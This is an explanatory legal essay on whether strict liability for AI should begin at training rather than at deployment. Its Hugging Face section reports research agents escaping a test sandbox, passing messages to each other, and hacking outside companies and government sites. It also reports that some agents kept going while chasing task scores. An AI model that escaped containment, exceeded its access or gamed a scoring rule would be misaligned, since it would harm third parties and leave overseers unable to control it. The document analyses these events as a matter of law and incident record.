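# Strict liability for training an AI model rather than for deploying it

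## Training, deployment and the point where liability begins

Liability is a legal duty to pay for an injury or take a punishment. Most liability rules for artificial intelligence apply when a company sells, releases or uses a model. Training-stage liability would apply earlier, when a developer creates or holds model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, whether or not anyone outside the company ever uses them. If that liability were strict, nobody would have to prove that the developer was careless.

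In the autumn of 2026, the American debate was mostly about who pays after an AI system causes harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks preferred existing liability law to new rules, although few precedents settle whether the developer or the user of a rogue system owes the damages. A bill from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Making liability begin at training would be a different kind of change from either approach.

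### How a model's weights come to exist

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. In a modern system, the function consists of a vast array of numbers, called weights, that no programmer writes by hand. Ramakrishnan describes how a model is trained in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. The developer collects a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet and some of it now generated by other models. It secures computing power, usually from a cloud company, and chooses an architecture, the structure that organises the weights. The weights start out more or less random. During pre-training, an algorithm gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights so that the next guess will be slightly better. Repeating this many times produces a "baseline"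 model, which can only predict how a text continues.

Post-training makes the model useful and sometimes dangerous. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples to follow instructions, learn a speciality or refuse to give advice on weapons. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Ramakrishnan credits one version, which uses problems with checkable answers, for most of the recent gains in mathematics and programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also found that improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training, though larger initial runs still help. A law that covered only the initial training run would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable.

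A developer can make a model more capable without changing its weights by letting it compute for longer before it answers, connecting it to outside tools, or wrapping it in software that brings out more of its ability. People may discover the best ways to do this long after training ends, so a model can become more dangerous while in storage.

A trained model is a file, so anyone with a copy can run it and, with modest skill, remove its refusals by fine-tuning. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that reliable testing has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

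Companies also use their models before customers can. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be released. The internal version may have fewer safeguards. According to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, companies often give researchers "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and an internal system may have access to company code or be able to launch new training runs.

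The last stage is release, though not every model is released. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests through a website or programming interface, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut people off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and nobody can recall them. In intermediate arrangements, selected organisations get earlier or greater access than the public.

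### Five points where liability could attach

1. The start of the training run. The developer has committed computing power but has no model yet, so the law can judge only by a proxy such as the planned amount of computation. This is the natural place for a permit. Copyright law may already reach this stage: *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that unlawful copying for training is a completed act, which later filtering of the model's outputs does not undo. The parallel is loose, since an author whose book the developer copied has a complaint on the first day. Nobody yet has one about a model that might some day help a poisoner.

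2. The completion of the weights. The dangerous thing now exists, and tests can reveal something of what it does. The difficulty is deciding when completion happens. Kwon and Casper note that companies can fine-tune internal systems continuously, without the fixed versions that customers demand. A rule would have to settle whether every update is a new act of creation.

3. Storage. Holding weights is a continuing state, so liability would last as long as the copy does. It could also reach a person who bought or stole the file and never trained anything. Deletion offers a way out that a rule about creation does not.

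4. First internal use. Some regulation already reaches this point, though it mostly imposes duties to plan and report. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, cover internal use explicitly but leave the key word "extensively" undefined, as Kwon and Casper found. They read the EU AI Act as reaching systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Stix and colleagues went through more than 20 American and European legal texts and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public release. A liability rule at this point would also have to say whether running a model in a safety test counts as using it.

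5. Release or transfer. Outsiders can see a release, which is much of its appeal as a trigger. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would allow enforcement only once a system leaves the company, on Kwon and Casper's reading. Senate negotiators have also sought a power to block unsafe models, which Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described alongside a proposed duty of care. Theft fits badly here, because the weights leave the building without the developer having handed them to anyone.

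### Negligence, strict liability and products liability

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets injured people sue for compensation, and negligence is its default rule. Under negligence, a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message owes compensation because a careful driver would have watched the road, but a driver who took reasonable care owes nothing. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that the duty to take reasonable care already covers developing, storing and releasing an AI system. Under existing law, a developer can therefore be liable for carelessness before release, but only if it causes harm and the injured person proves fault.

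Strict liability makes people liable for harm they cause even if they were not at fault. If a tiger escapes from a sound cage and mauls a neighbour, its keeper is still liable. Van der Merwe and colleagues also give the example of storing explosives in a populated area. Courts reserve strict liability for activities they judge abnormally dangerous, and they are reluctant to add new ones. The injured person still has to prove the injury and its cause.

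Products liability law lets people sue manufacturers over defective goods, such as a toaster whose bad wiring starts a kitchen fire. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe its rules, which lawyers often call strict, as a mixture of stricter and more negligence-like standards that varies from state to state. Courts have not settled whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act would apply products liability law to AI systems, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley. But products liability normally depends on a sale or distribution, so it would not normally cover a model that is never sold or distributed.

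All of this is civil liability, in which the injured party brings the case and the usual remedy is money paid to that party. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and the penalty is a fine or a prison sentence. A crime does not need a victim, so a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still committed one. Lawmakers can impose both kinds of liability at once. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports on a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

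In criminal law, "strict" also means that prosecutors need not prove a guilty mind on some element of the offence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues for strict offences where developers create agents that cause systemic risks, and compares those developers with chemical companies whose products get into waterways. The comparison supports a rule about escape better than a rule about training, because the chemical company's offence occurs when the chemical gets out, not when it is made.

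### Three forms of a training rule

To name training as the trigger does not settle what the developer owes, or to whom.

A harm-based rule makes the developer compensate people whom the model injures. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes one for AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous. It would class creating and operating such systems as abnormally dangerous and impose strict, "joint and several" liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties. The victim would base the claim on the training, but no one would have to pay until someone had been harmed.

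The prospect of paying can still change what a developer does beforehand. If there were a one-in-1,000 chance each year that thieves would take a model's weights and cause $5 billion of damage, a developer under strict liability would expect to pay an average of $5 million a year, provided it could pay the full amount. Under negligence, a developer with reasonable security would expect to pay nothing, so third parties would bear the remaining risk.

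An act-based rule penalises creating or holding the weights, whether or not harm results. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a current American example, a bill that would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. The bill's definition includes a system that someone could easily modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases. An act-based offence need not be strict, since a legislature could require proof that the developer knew what the model could do.

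Under a licence regime, developers may train models with permission, and they are penalised for training without it or breaking its conditions. Accounts of the Sanders bill differ on when developers would need permission. Cappelletti described a pause on advanced development until federal rules exist, followed by approval before deployment. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described a permit requirement for any work on advanced AI. A company that trains advanced models without deploying them would therefore need a permit only under Wilkins's account. In September, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. By November, Democrats were preparing to take control, though Wilkins thought it unclear whether the party's moderates would support the bill.

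Scholars disagree about whether liability or advance regulation should take priority. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) favors penalizing harmful outcomes over restricting particular actions beforehand. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, partly because the threat of damages becomes a weaker deterrent once the possible harm exceeds what a company is worth. This objection is strongest for catastrophic risks, which are the main reason to consider strict liability for training.

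### One model, two endings

Suppose a developer trains a model that can help a novice design a pathogen. Tests reveal the ability, and the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and never releases them. This is plausible. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models had reached the company's threshold for meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, as Ramakrishnan notes.

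In one ending, thieves copy the model's weights, remove its refusals and use it to make a pathogen that injures many people. In the other, nobody copies or uses the weights before the developer deletes them.

| Rule | Thieves misuse the weights | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-based strict liability for training | The developer owes the victims damages, without proof of carelessness | The developer owes nothing |
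| Act-based penalty for creating or holding the weights | The developer faces a fine or prison; victims need a separate claim | The developer faces the same fine or prison |
| Licence regime, developer licensed | No penalty for training, but perhaps one for breaking a security condition; victims need a separate claim | The developer owes nothing if it kept to its conditions |
| Licence regime, developer unlicensed | The developer faces a penalty for unlicensed training; victims need a separate claim | The developer faces the same penalty |
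| Liability that starts at release | The developer owes nothing under this rule; victims need a separate claim | The developer owes nothing |

The "separate claim" would usually be negligence. If the developer protected the weights badly, the victims might well win, and a strict rule would mainly spare them from having to prove negligence. If a foreign intelligence service broke through defences that were reasonable by any standard, the victims would probably lose. These victims gain most from harm-based training liability. The thieves are liable under any rule, but they may be impossible to find or sue.

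Even under strict liability, the victims would have to connect the pathogen to this particular model, and the developer would argue that the theft broke the chain of causation. Courts tend to accept that argument when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. A developer whose own tests had revealed the danger would struggle to show that the misuse was unforeseeable, but it would still be better for a statute to address theft expressly.

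Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, so a developer that trained the model illegally might have to compensate the victims as well as pay penalties to the state. Unless the legislature has said otherwise, a licensed developer can still be liable, because complying with regulation is typically necessary to avoid liability but not sufficient.

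In the ending without a theft, there is nobody to compensate, so only the act-based penalty or the rule against unlicensed training has any effect. The developer behaved identically in both endings, which differ only in whether a theft occurred. An act-based rule therefore treats them alike, though punishing a company whose model hurt no one can seem harsh. Under a harm-based rule, the developer's liability depends on chance. The act-based rule can be hard to enforce, however, because with no victim and no release there may be nothing to alert the authorities. Kwon and Casper observe that regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist, let alone what those systems can do.

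## Harm from models that were never released

An unreleased model may cause harm if someone steals its weights, or while its developer is testing it or using it internally. If a special liability rule applies only from release, victims of such harm in the United States will nearly always have to prove negligence instead.

### Five cases that products liability misses

Products liability might avoid that burden, and courts have begun to accept that AI systems can be products. Ramakrishnan cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal trial court in Florida took that view of chatbots in 2025. The bigger obstacle is that products liability requires a sale or distribution, and Ramakrishnan uses five cases of careless developers to show why.

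If an insider steals the poorly guarded weights of an unreleased model and uses the model to kill many people, products liability does not apply, because the developer sold nothing. Negligence does apply, because the duty of reasonable care includes taking care not to equip a criminal. Courts sometimes make an exception to this duty for crimes by third parties, but they often decline to when the criminal stole something dangerous from the defendant and the harm was severe and easy to foresee, as in *United States v. Stevens*, a 2008 case about anthrax.

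Weights can also be stolen in transit. If a developer sends a model to a government agency for classified safety testing without taking proper precautions, a foreign adversary could intercept it. Sending a model out for testing is not a sale, so the victims would again have only a negligence claim. Developers do move weights physically. For example, OpenAI staff, with an armed escort, carried the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. But the laboratory was installing that model for its own use, and a court might treat such a delivery as commercial supply.

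The same gap exists when a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release but lends a copy to a trusted outside tester. If a malicious employee of the tester steals the copy, and proper checks would have exposed that employee, the developer has been negligent but still has not distributed a product commercially.

Liability for open-weight release is less clear-cut. In Ramakrishnan's example, a teenager downloads a model that the developer failed to test properly, and the model induces the teenager to self-harm. If the developer gave the model away to increase demand for something else it sells, products liability arguably applies, because the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, counts some free supply of that kind as commercial. If the developer had no commercial motive, products liability almost certainly does not apply. Negligence applies with or without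 a commercial motive, unless a court makes a policy exception. A statute that used only the word "release" would also cover both cases, since the developer has published the weights.

In the last case, the developer uses an unreleased model as a sales agent for its other chatbots on internet message boards. The model encourages a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and he attacks the brother. The developer is using the model to make money but has not sold or distributed it to anyone. The developer still owes a duty of reasonable care if the danger was foreseeable.

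Judges could extend products liability to cover unreleased models. Some states already apply it to leased and loaned goods, though only where the supplier had a commercial motive. Ramakrishnan warns that dropping this requirement would have side effects, because the doctrine makes everyone in the chain of distribution liable. If giving a model away without a commercial motive counted, a hobbyist who built a free application on it could be liable along with the original developer. This is a good objection to extending the doctrine to open-weight models, but a weaker one for models that are only stored or used internally, because there is no hobbyist further down the chain. A legislature could also write a rule that applied only to developers.

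Products liability also focuses jurors on the wrong thing. Under California's standard instruction on defective design, they weigh the risks of a product's design against its benefits and consider whether a safer alternative was feasible. When an insider steals the weights, the failure is in the company's security, and redesigning the model might have made no difference. In a negligence case, jurors consider what a careful company would have done.

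Negligence can be hard to prove because an injured person may have no evidence of carelessness beyond the model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let such cases reach a jury without more evidence when a model's conduct closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly defies legitimate expectations of safety. That would give victims some of the benefit of strict liability, but a developer could still defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

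### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of the models' abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on the models escaped the sandbox and searched outside services for solutions to their tasks. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

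OpenAI also published a technical report, which traces the problem back to May:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's activity |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents left messages for one another on an internal server and gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended | Training |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents misusing the server; they advised that the run need not stop | Testing |
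| 5–7 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, took it offline and made repairs, then resumed testing | Testing |
| 8 July | Agents regained access to the internet | Testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Testing |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, connected it to Hugging Face and disclosed its role | Testing, then investigation |

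The agents ran code on 41 of the production machines that process Hugging Face's datasets and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's reconstruction covered four and a half days and about 17,600 actions, according to The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026). Much of this effort was unnecessary even for cheating, since many agents already had the answers they needed and continued because they had misjudged how OpenAI would score them.

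The attack affected other companies too. Agents took over a customer's application on Modal, an AI cloud platform. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services. They used one to relay the attack and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but did not know whose model was involved. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, relayed a Reuters report that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI's own dates imply a longer gap, since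 agents reached the internet on 8 July and the alert came on 19 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

In September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public about an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack a Department of Education website (DiMolfetta,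 *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, 2026). This also happened during testing, according to *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026).

The government incidents seem to have done much less damage. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports two crude, failed hacking attempts found in public web records, one on the U.S. Education Department and one on Canada's national library and archives. The records showed no agents reaching non-public information, and the evidence does not firmly tie the agents to OpenAI. An act-based rule could still punish a failed attempt, for which a harm-based rule would produce little or no compensation.

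### What Hugging Face could claim

OpenAI had not sold or distributed the research model, so products liability would not help Hugging Face recover losses the model caused. A negligence claim would have unusually good evidence. Staff had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, and others let a test continue after the June alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report showed that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

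OpenAI could point out that its agents used previously unknown flaws and that it had repaired the server before it resumed testing. It also maintains that the leaders who handled the July alert did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. A jury might accept that, or it might equally ask why OpenAI, which had watched its agents escape in May, did not make sure that those leaders knew.

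Hugging Face could find it harder to recover damages for the kind of loss it suffered than to prove fault. It lost control of data and had to clean up its systems, but the general duty of care concerns physical harm, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would, and this breach fits that description well. A strict liability rule limited to physical harm would not help Hugging Face either, whether liability attached at training or at release.

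A victim also has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but could not identify the company behind it until OpenAI came forward. When a model is on the market, investigators may recognise it or ask its developer for customer records, but outsiders may not know that an internal model exists. Strict liability would not solve this problem, so a rule that covered unreleased models would work better alongside a duty to keep logs and report incidents.

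### Training, testing or internal use

Some commentators drew a broad lesson from the breach. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, for example, Porcaro (2026) favours strict liability for harm from testing or using advanced models. The breach less clearly supports liability that begins with training.

There is some evidence that training contributed to the harm. Agents first gained unintended internet access during training runs, and some used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face in May. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe its systems became more common during a run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. The company thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the July tests.

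The model broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI was running it on very hard hacking tasks, with reduced safeguards and in a sandbox that failed. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The same weights might have hurt nobody if the sandbox had been stronger or if OpenAI had decided to stop in June. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model, which sharply reduced the danger without destroying the weights.

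A rule on internal use would therefore cover the July breach at least as well as a rule on training. It would need to define "internal use" carefully, because modern reinforcement learning also involves running a model. An agent in training may write code, operate a computer and send requests to other machines. If "internal use" meant only use after training had finished, the rule would not cover the activity in May.

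In OpenAI's case, whether liability attaches to training or to use makes little difference to who pays, since one company trained and tested the model. It matters more when different organizations do the training and testing. Porcaro mentions that a model tried to breach the UK AI Security Institute's own systems during a test there. If such a model had escaped and damaged somebody else's systems, a rule on use would have made the institute liable, while a rule on training would have made the developer liable. The institute would have controlled the sandbox, but the developer would have known more about the model's training and would probably have had more money to pay damages.

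Theft is the better argument for triggering liability earlier, because a rule on internal use does not cover weights stolen before the developer uses them.

### Europe's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's updated product liability law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that businesses place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

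A business places a product on the market when it first supplies the product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Merely storing a model's weights does not count. A manufacturer has a defence if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so a developer whose unused model was stolen would normally escape liability under the directive.

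Internal use is harder to classify. The directive defines "putting into service" as the first use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, of a product that has not been placed on the market. A company that used its own unreleased model to run its sales operation in Paris could meet that definition. The argument is weaker for a safety test, and it fails for a model that the company uses only in the United States, even if the damage occurs in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, raised a similar doubt about whether Europe's rules cover the model that OpenAI blamed for the breach.

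The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It therefore doesn't cover a volunteer who publishes a model for free, but a company cannot rely on the exclusion merely because the download is free. A manufacturer that builds a volunteer's software into a commercial product can be liable for a defect in that software, but the volunteer is not. This avoids the result that worried Ramakrishnan, in which a hobbyist shares the liability of a large developer.

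Hugging Face could not have used the directive in any event, because only natural persons can claim compensation under it. They can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for some damage to property and data, but not for data they use professionally. Victims can still sue under national fault laws, but a European harmed by an unreleased model may then have to prove carelessness, much as an American would.

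### Two American bills

Two proposals in Congress come closer to covering the Hugging Face breach. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced one by 1 October, days after the disclosures about government websites. As Graham describes it, the bill would cover both the developers and the operators of AI agents that hack. Existing hacking offences mainly target people who deliberately enter a computer without permission, so they are a poor fit for a break-in that no human directed.

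Under that description, liability depends on the hacking, not on the release of a model. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, in the ordinary sense of the words, of the agents that entered Hugging Face, so the bill would cover it unless the definitions were limited to commercial products. The bill would do less for the victims of other accidents. If someone used stolen weights to design a pathogen, the theft itself might involve hacking, but the people the pathogen injured would not be victims of hacking by an AI agent.

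Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act has a broader subject. Wu describes it as draft legislation to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. The Act is meant to help third parties such as Hugging Face, which was not using OpenAI's model when the model attacked it. If the Act applied only to agents that the developer had already released, it would exclude claimants like Hugging Face. Without that requirement, it could cover internal testing, but it would still be closer to a rule on use than to a rule on training because it focuses on what agents do.

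In October, the Hawley–Murphy bill had just been introduced and the CLAIM Act was still a draft. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

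## Training as an abnormally dangerous activity

Neither of the two bills would make training itself the basis of liability, but a much older branch of tort law, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, might. Several scholars want courts or legislatures to treat the development of frontier models as such an activity, though they usually mean development and release together. The old cases conflict on the narrower question of whether training alone, or keeping the weights afterwards, would qualify.

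### Rylands v Fletcher and the meaning of "escape"

The doctrine comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case that the House of Lords decided in 1868. John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts beneath the site and failed to seal them. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded a mine that Thomas Fletcher was working nearby. Rylands had to pay for the damage even though he had not been careless himself. The judges reasoned that a person who brings something dangerous onto land and keeps it there does so "at his peril", so he is liable if it escapes and does damage, however careful he was. The Lords added that the use of the land must be "non-natural", which later judges took to mean something like unusual.

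This rule does not require the developer to sell or release the model. A developer that trains a model and stores the weights has created and kept something dangerous, much as Rylands collected water. But if the reservoir had held, Rylands would have owed Fletcher nothing. The case therefore supports liability for training that causes harm, but not penalties for training that has caused none.

What would count as an escape is less obvious. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, unlike water that leaves a reservoir and floods a mine. A court could still reasonably call the theft an escape, because the developer has no control over the copy. The Hugging Face breach is harder to describe as an escape, since the agents did their damage over the internet while the weights presumably stayed on OpenAI's machines. That is more like smoke or vibration from a factory than a flood,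 though English courts have sometimes applied the rule to smoke and vibration too.

Later English decisions would limit how the rule applies to AI. In *Read v J. Lyons & Co.* (1947), a shell exploded in a munitions factory and injured an inspector. The House of Lords rejected her claim because nothing had left the premises, so someone injured by a model inside the developer's laboratory would probably lose too. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), the judges excused an occupier from liability for a flood because a stranger had deliberately caused it by blocking a washbasin. A developer could raise the same defence if someone stole a model's weights and used them to cause harm. The usual reply is that the developer should have foreseen and prevented the theft, but that makes the case depend on carelessness again.

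### The Restatement tests

American courts were reluctant to adopt *Rylands* as a general principle but readily held blasters strictly liable. In 1938 the American Law Institute, the private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes the Restatements, drew a general rule from both lines of cases. An activity was "ultrahazardous" if even the utmost care could not eliminate its risk of serious harm and it was not a matter of common usage.

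The Second Restatement replaced this definition in 1977 with six factors, in its section 520. The judge weighs them, not the jury, and an activity can qualify without meeting all six. Training and release come out differently:

| Factor in section 520 | Training a model and keeping the weights | Releasing it |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk of some harm | Low for most runs; higher if the model can act on outside computers or is worth stealing | Higher, since far more people can misuse the model |
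| Harm likely to be great | Depends on the model's abilities | Depends on the same abilities |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Disputed: isolation and security remove much of it, but perhaps not against a hostile state | Strong for open weights, which nobody can recall; weaker for a closed release |
| Not a matter of common usage | Strong for frontier models, which few companies train | Weaker, since using released models is ordinary |
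| Inappropriate to the place | Hardly relevant, because the harm can travel over a network | Hardly relevant |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Plausible for a dangerous model that sits in storage; weaker if it does useful research | Weaker, since the public gets more of the benefit |

A judge applying these factors would be unlikely to call training in general abnormally dangerous. A better candidate is training a model that the developer expects could help a novice make a biological weapon. Even then, much would depend on the third factor, and a developer could call security experts to testify that proper precautions would have been enough.

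Section 20 of the Third Restatement, published in 2010, sets a two-part test. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. The test helps claimants by dropping value to the community as a separate factor, but it hurts them by making common usage decisive, when it was previously one of six considerations.

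The test's reference to reasonable care by everyone could weaken a claim based on theft, because a person who steals a model to make a pathogen is plainly not taking reasonable care. A developer could argue that the test covers only the risk that remains when nobody misbehaves, and that stored weights pose almost none. This argument would be weaker if the model itself did the damage during training. If agents got out during training, as OpenAI's did in May 2026, and shut down a hospital's computers, there might be no human wrongdoer to blame.

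Whether training is a matter of common usage depends on how a court describes the activity. If the activity is training frontier models, hardly anyone does it. The Restatement treats making and storing explosives as uncommon because few people do it, although many public works depend on explosives. But the Third Restatement's commentary also treats electricity supply as common usage, even where a single company runs the wires, because the wires reach almost every building. A developer whose models are in daily use everywhere would compare itself to the electricity company, but the comparison is weak for a model the developer has not released.

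### Explosives and wild animals

The closest American precedent for stolen weights is *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co* (1978), a case about stolen explosives. The Supreme Court of Alaska held the company that leased a storage magazine and the company that ran it liable, without proof of fault, for an explosion there. Four young men had broken into the magazine, in the suburbs north of Anchorage, and set a charge, apparently to cover up their own recent theft of explosives from the site. About 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up early on 7 December 1973, damaging buildings within two miles and some farther away. The federal government had set the land aside for this kind of storage, and the magazine apparently complied with federal rules on its location.

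The companies had argued that their storage was useful and appropriately located, and that the court should weigh the six factors before holding them liable. The judges thought the companies would lose on that test too, but declined to use it for explosives, because weighing risks, precautions and locations was too much like a negligence inquiry and more than a century of decisions had already settled the question of liability for explosives. A claimant suing over AI training could not rely on this part of the ruling, because there is no similar body of decisions about model weights, and the court accepted that judges may well need the six factors for unfamiliar hazards.

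The companies also argued that the thieves' deliberate act broke the chain of causation. This is the argument an AI developer would most want to win, but the Alaskan companies lost it. They knew that intruders had broken into their magazines at least six times before, and it is not highly extraordinary for thieves to destroy a building to cover their tracks. The harm also came from an explosion, the risk that made the storage dangerous, so it did not matter whether anyone could have foreseen exactly how it would happen. The Supreme Court of Alaska put the loss on those who had created the risk for the benefit of their own business rather than on neighbours who had nothing to do with it. A developer is in much the same position if it knows that foreign intelligence services want its weights and knows from its own tests what the weights can do.

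The precedent is still weaker than it looks. The damage came from explosives in the magazine, not from those the thieves had carried off. If the thieves had used the stolen explosives to blow up a bank in another town, the case would have been harder, and much closer to one about stolen weights. Explosives can also go off by accident, through lightning or a stray spark, while weights on a disk do nothing until somebody runs them. And not every state is as strict as Alaska. The Alaska court acknowledged, citing cases from Colorado and New Mexico, that some states imposed strict liability for storing explosives only if the site was inappropriate.

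Wild animals are a better comparison for a model that acts on its own. A tiger's keeper is liable even though no person decides that the tiger will bite, and the liability comes with possession, whether or not the keeper ever sells or exhibits the animal. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* uses both the pet tiger and the blaster to explain why frontier developers should pay. The tiger fits the July breach quite well, since nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. It does not fit theft, because someone who steals a tiger and sets it on a person is using it as a weapon.

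The animal rule would also differ slightly from a rule on training, because it makes the keeper liable rather than the breeder. A government institute that held a model for testing would therefore be liable if the model escaped, as it would under a rule on use. A developer that deleted its weights would not be liable for later accidents, as long as no other copy existed.

The keeper of a tiger is strictly liable even if that particular tiger is gentle, because the law treats the whole species as wild. AI models are not divided into species, so a court would have to decide case by case which ones are dangerous enough for strict liability.

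### Guns

Case law on handguns weakens the argument that training is an abnormally dangerous activity. In July 1982, a prisoner escaping from Rocky Butte Jail in Oregon shot Irving Burkett in the head with a .22 pistol designed to fit on a belt buckle. Burkett sued the manufacturers, arguing that designing, making and marketing such a gun was abnormally dangerous. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court rejected this argument. It held that the danger had to come from the activity itself, and that making and selling a gun without a defect was not especially dangerous until somebody misused the gun. The judges thought that using the gun might qualify as abnormally dangerous.

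Judge John Minor Wisdom, of a federal appeals court, read the Restatement as covering activities that can directly hurt people nearby, such as storing dynamite in a city. Ramakrishnan points out that the Third Restatement's commentary takes the same view of gun sales. Courts have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on the sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to the people who use them.

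The Oregon court's reasoning about manufacturing in *Burkett* applies easily to training. A completed training run hurts nobody. If a terrorist might use the model to design a pathogen, the danger lies in that use, and under *Burkett* the developer is not strictly liable for it. A claimant might reply that gun makers deliberately put their product into the world, while the developer, like the companies in Anchorage, was storing something it knew was too dangerous to let out. That argument is respectable, but it relies on the storage of the weights and does little to show that creating them was dangerous. A claimant hurt by agents that escaped during training would have a stronger case, because the training would have caused the harm directly.

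*Bridges v. Parrish*, a 2013 North Carolina case that Ramakrishnan also cites, involved gun owners rather than sellers. A couple's 52-year-old son, who had a record of violence, took a gun they kept at home and shot the woman he was seeing. She sued the parents for negligent storage, and the state's highest court dismissed her claim. The court reasoned that lawfully possessing a dangerous thing did not make its owners automatically liable for a crime by someone who took it, and that any change was a matter for the legislature.

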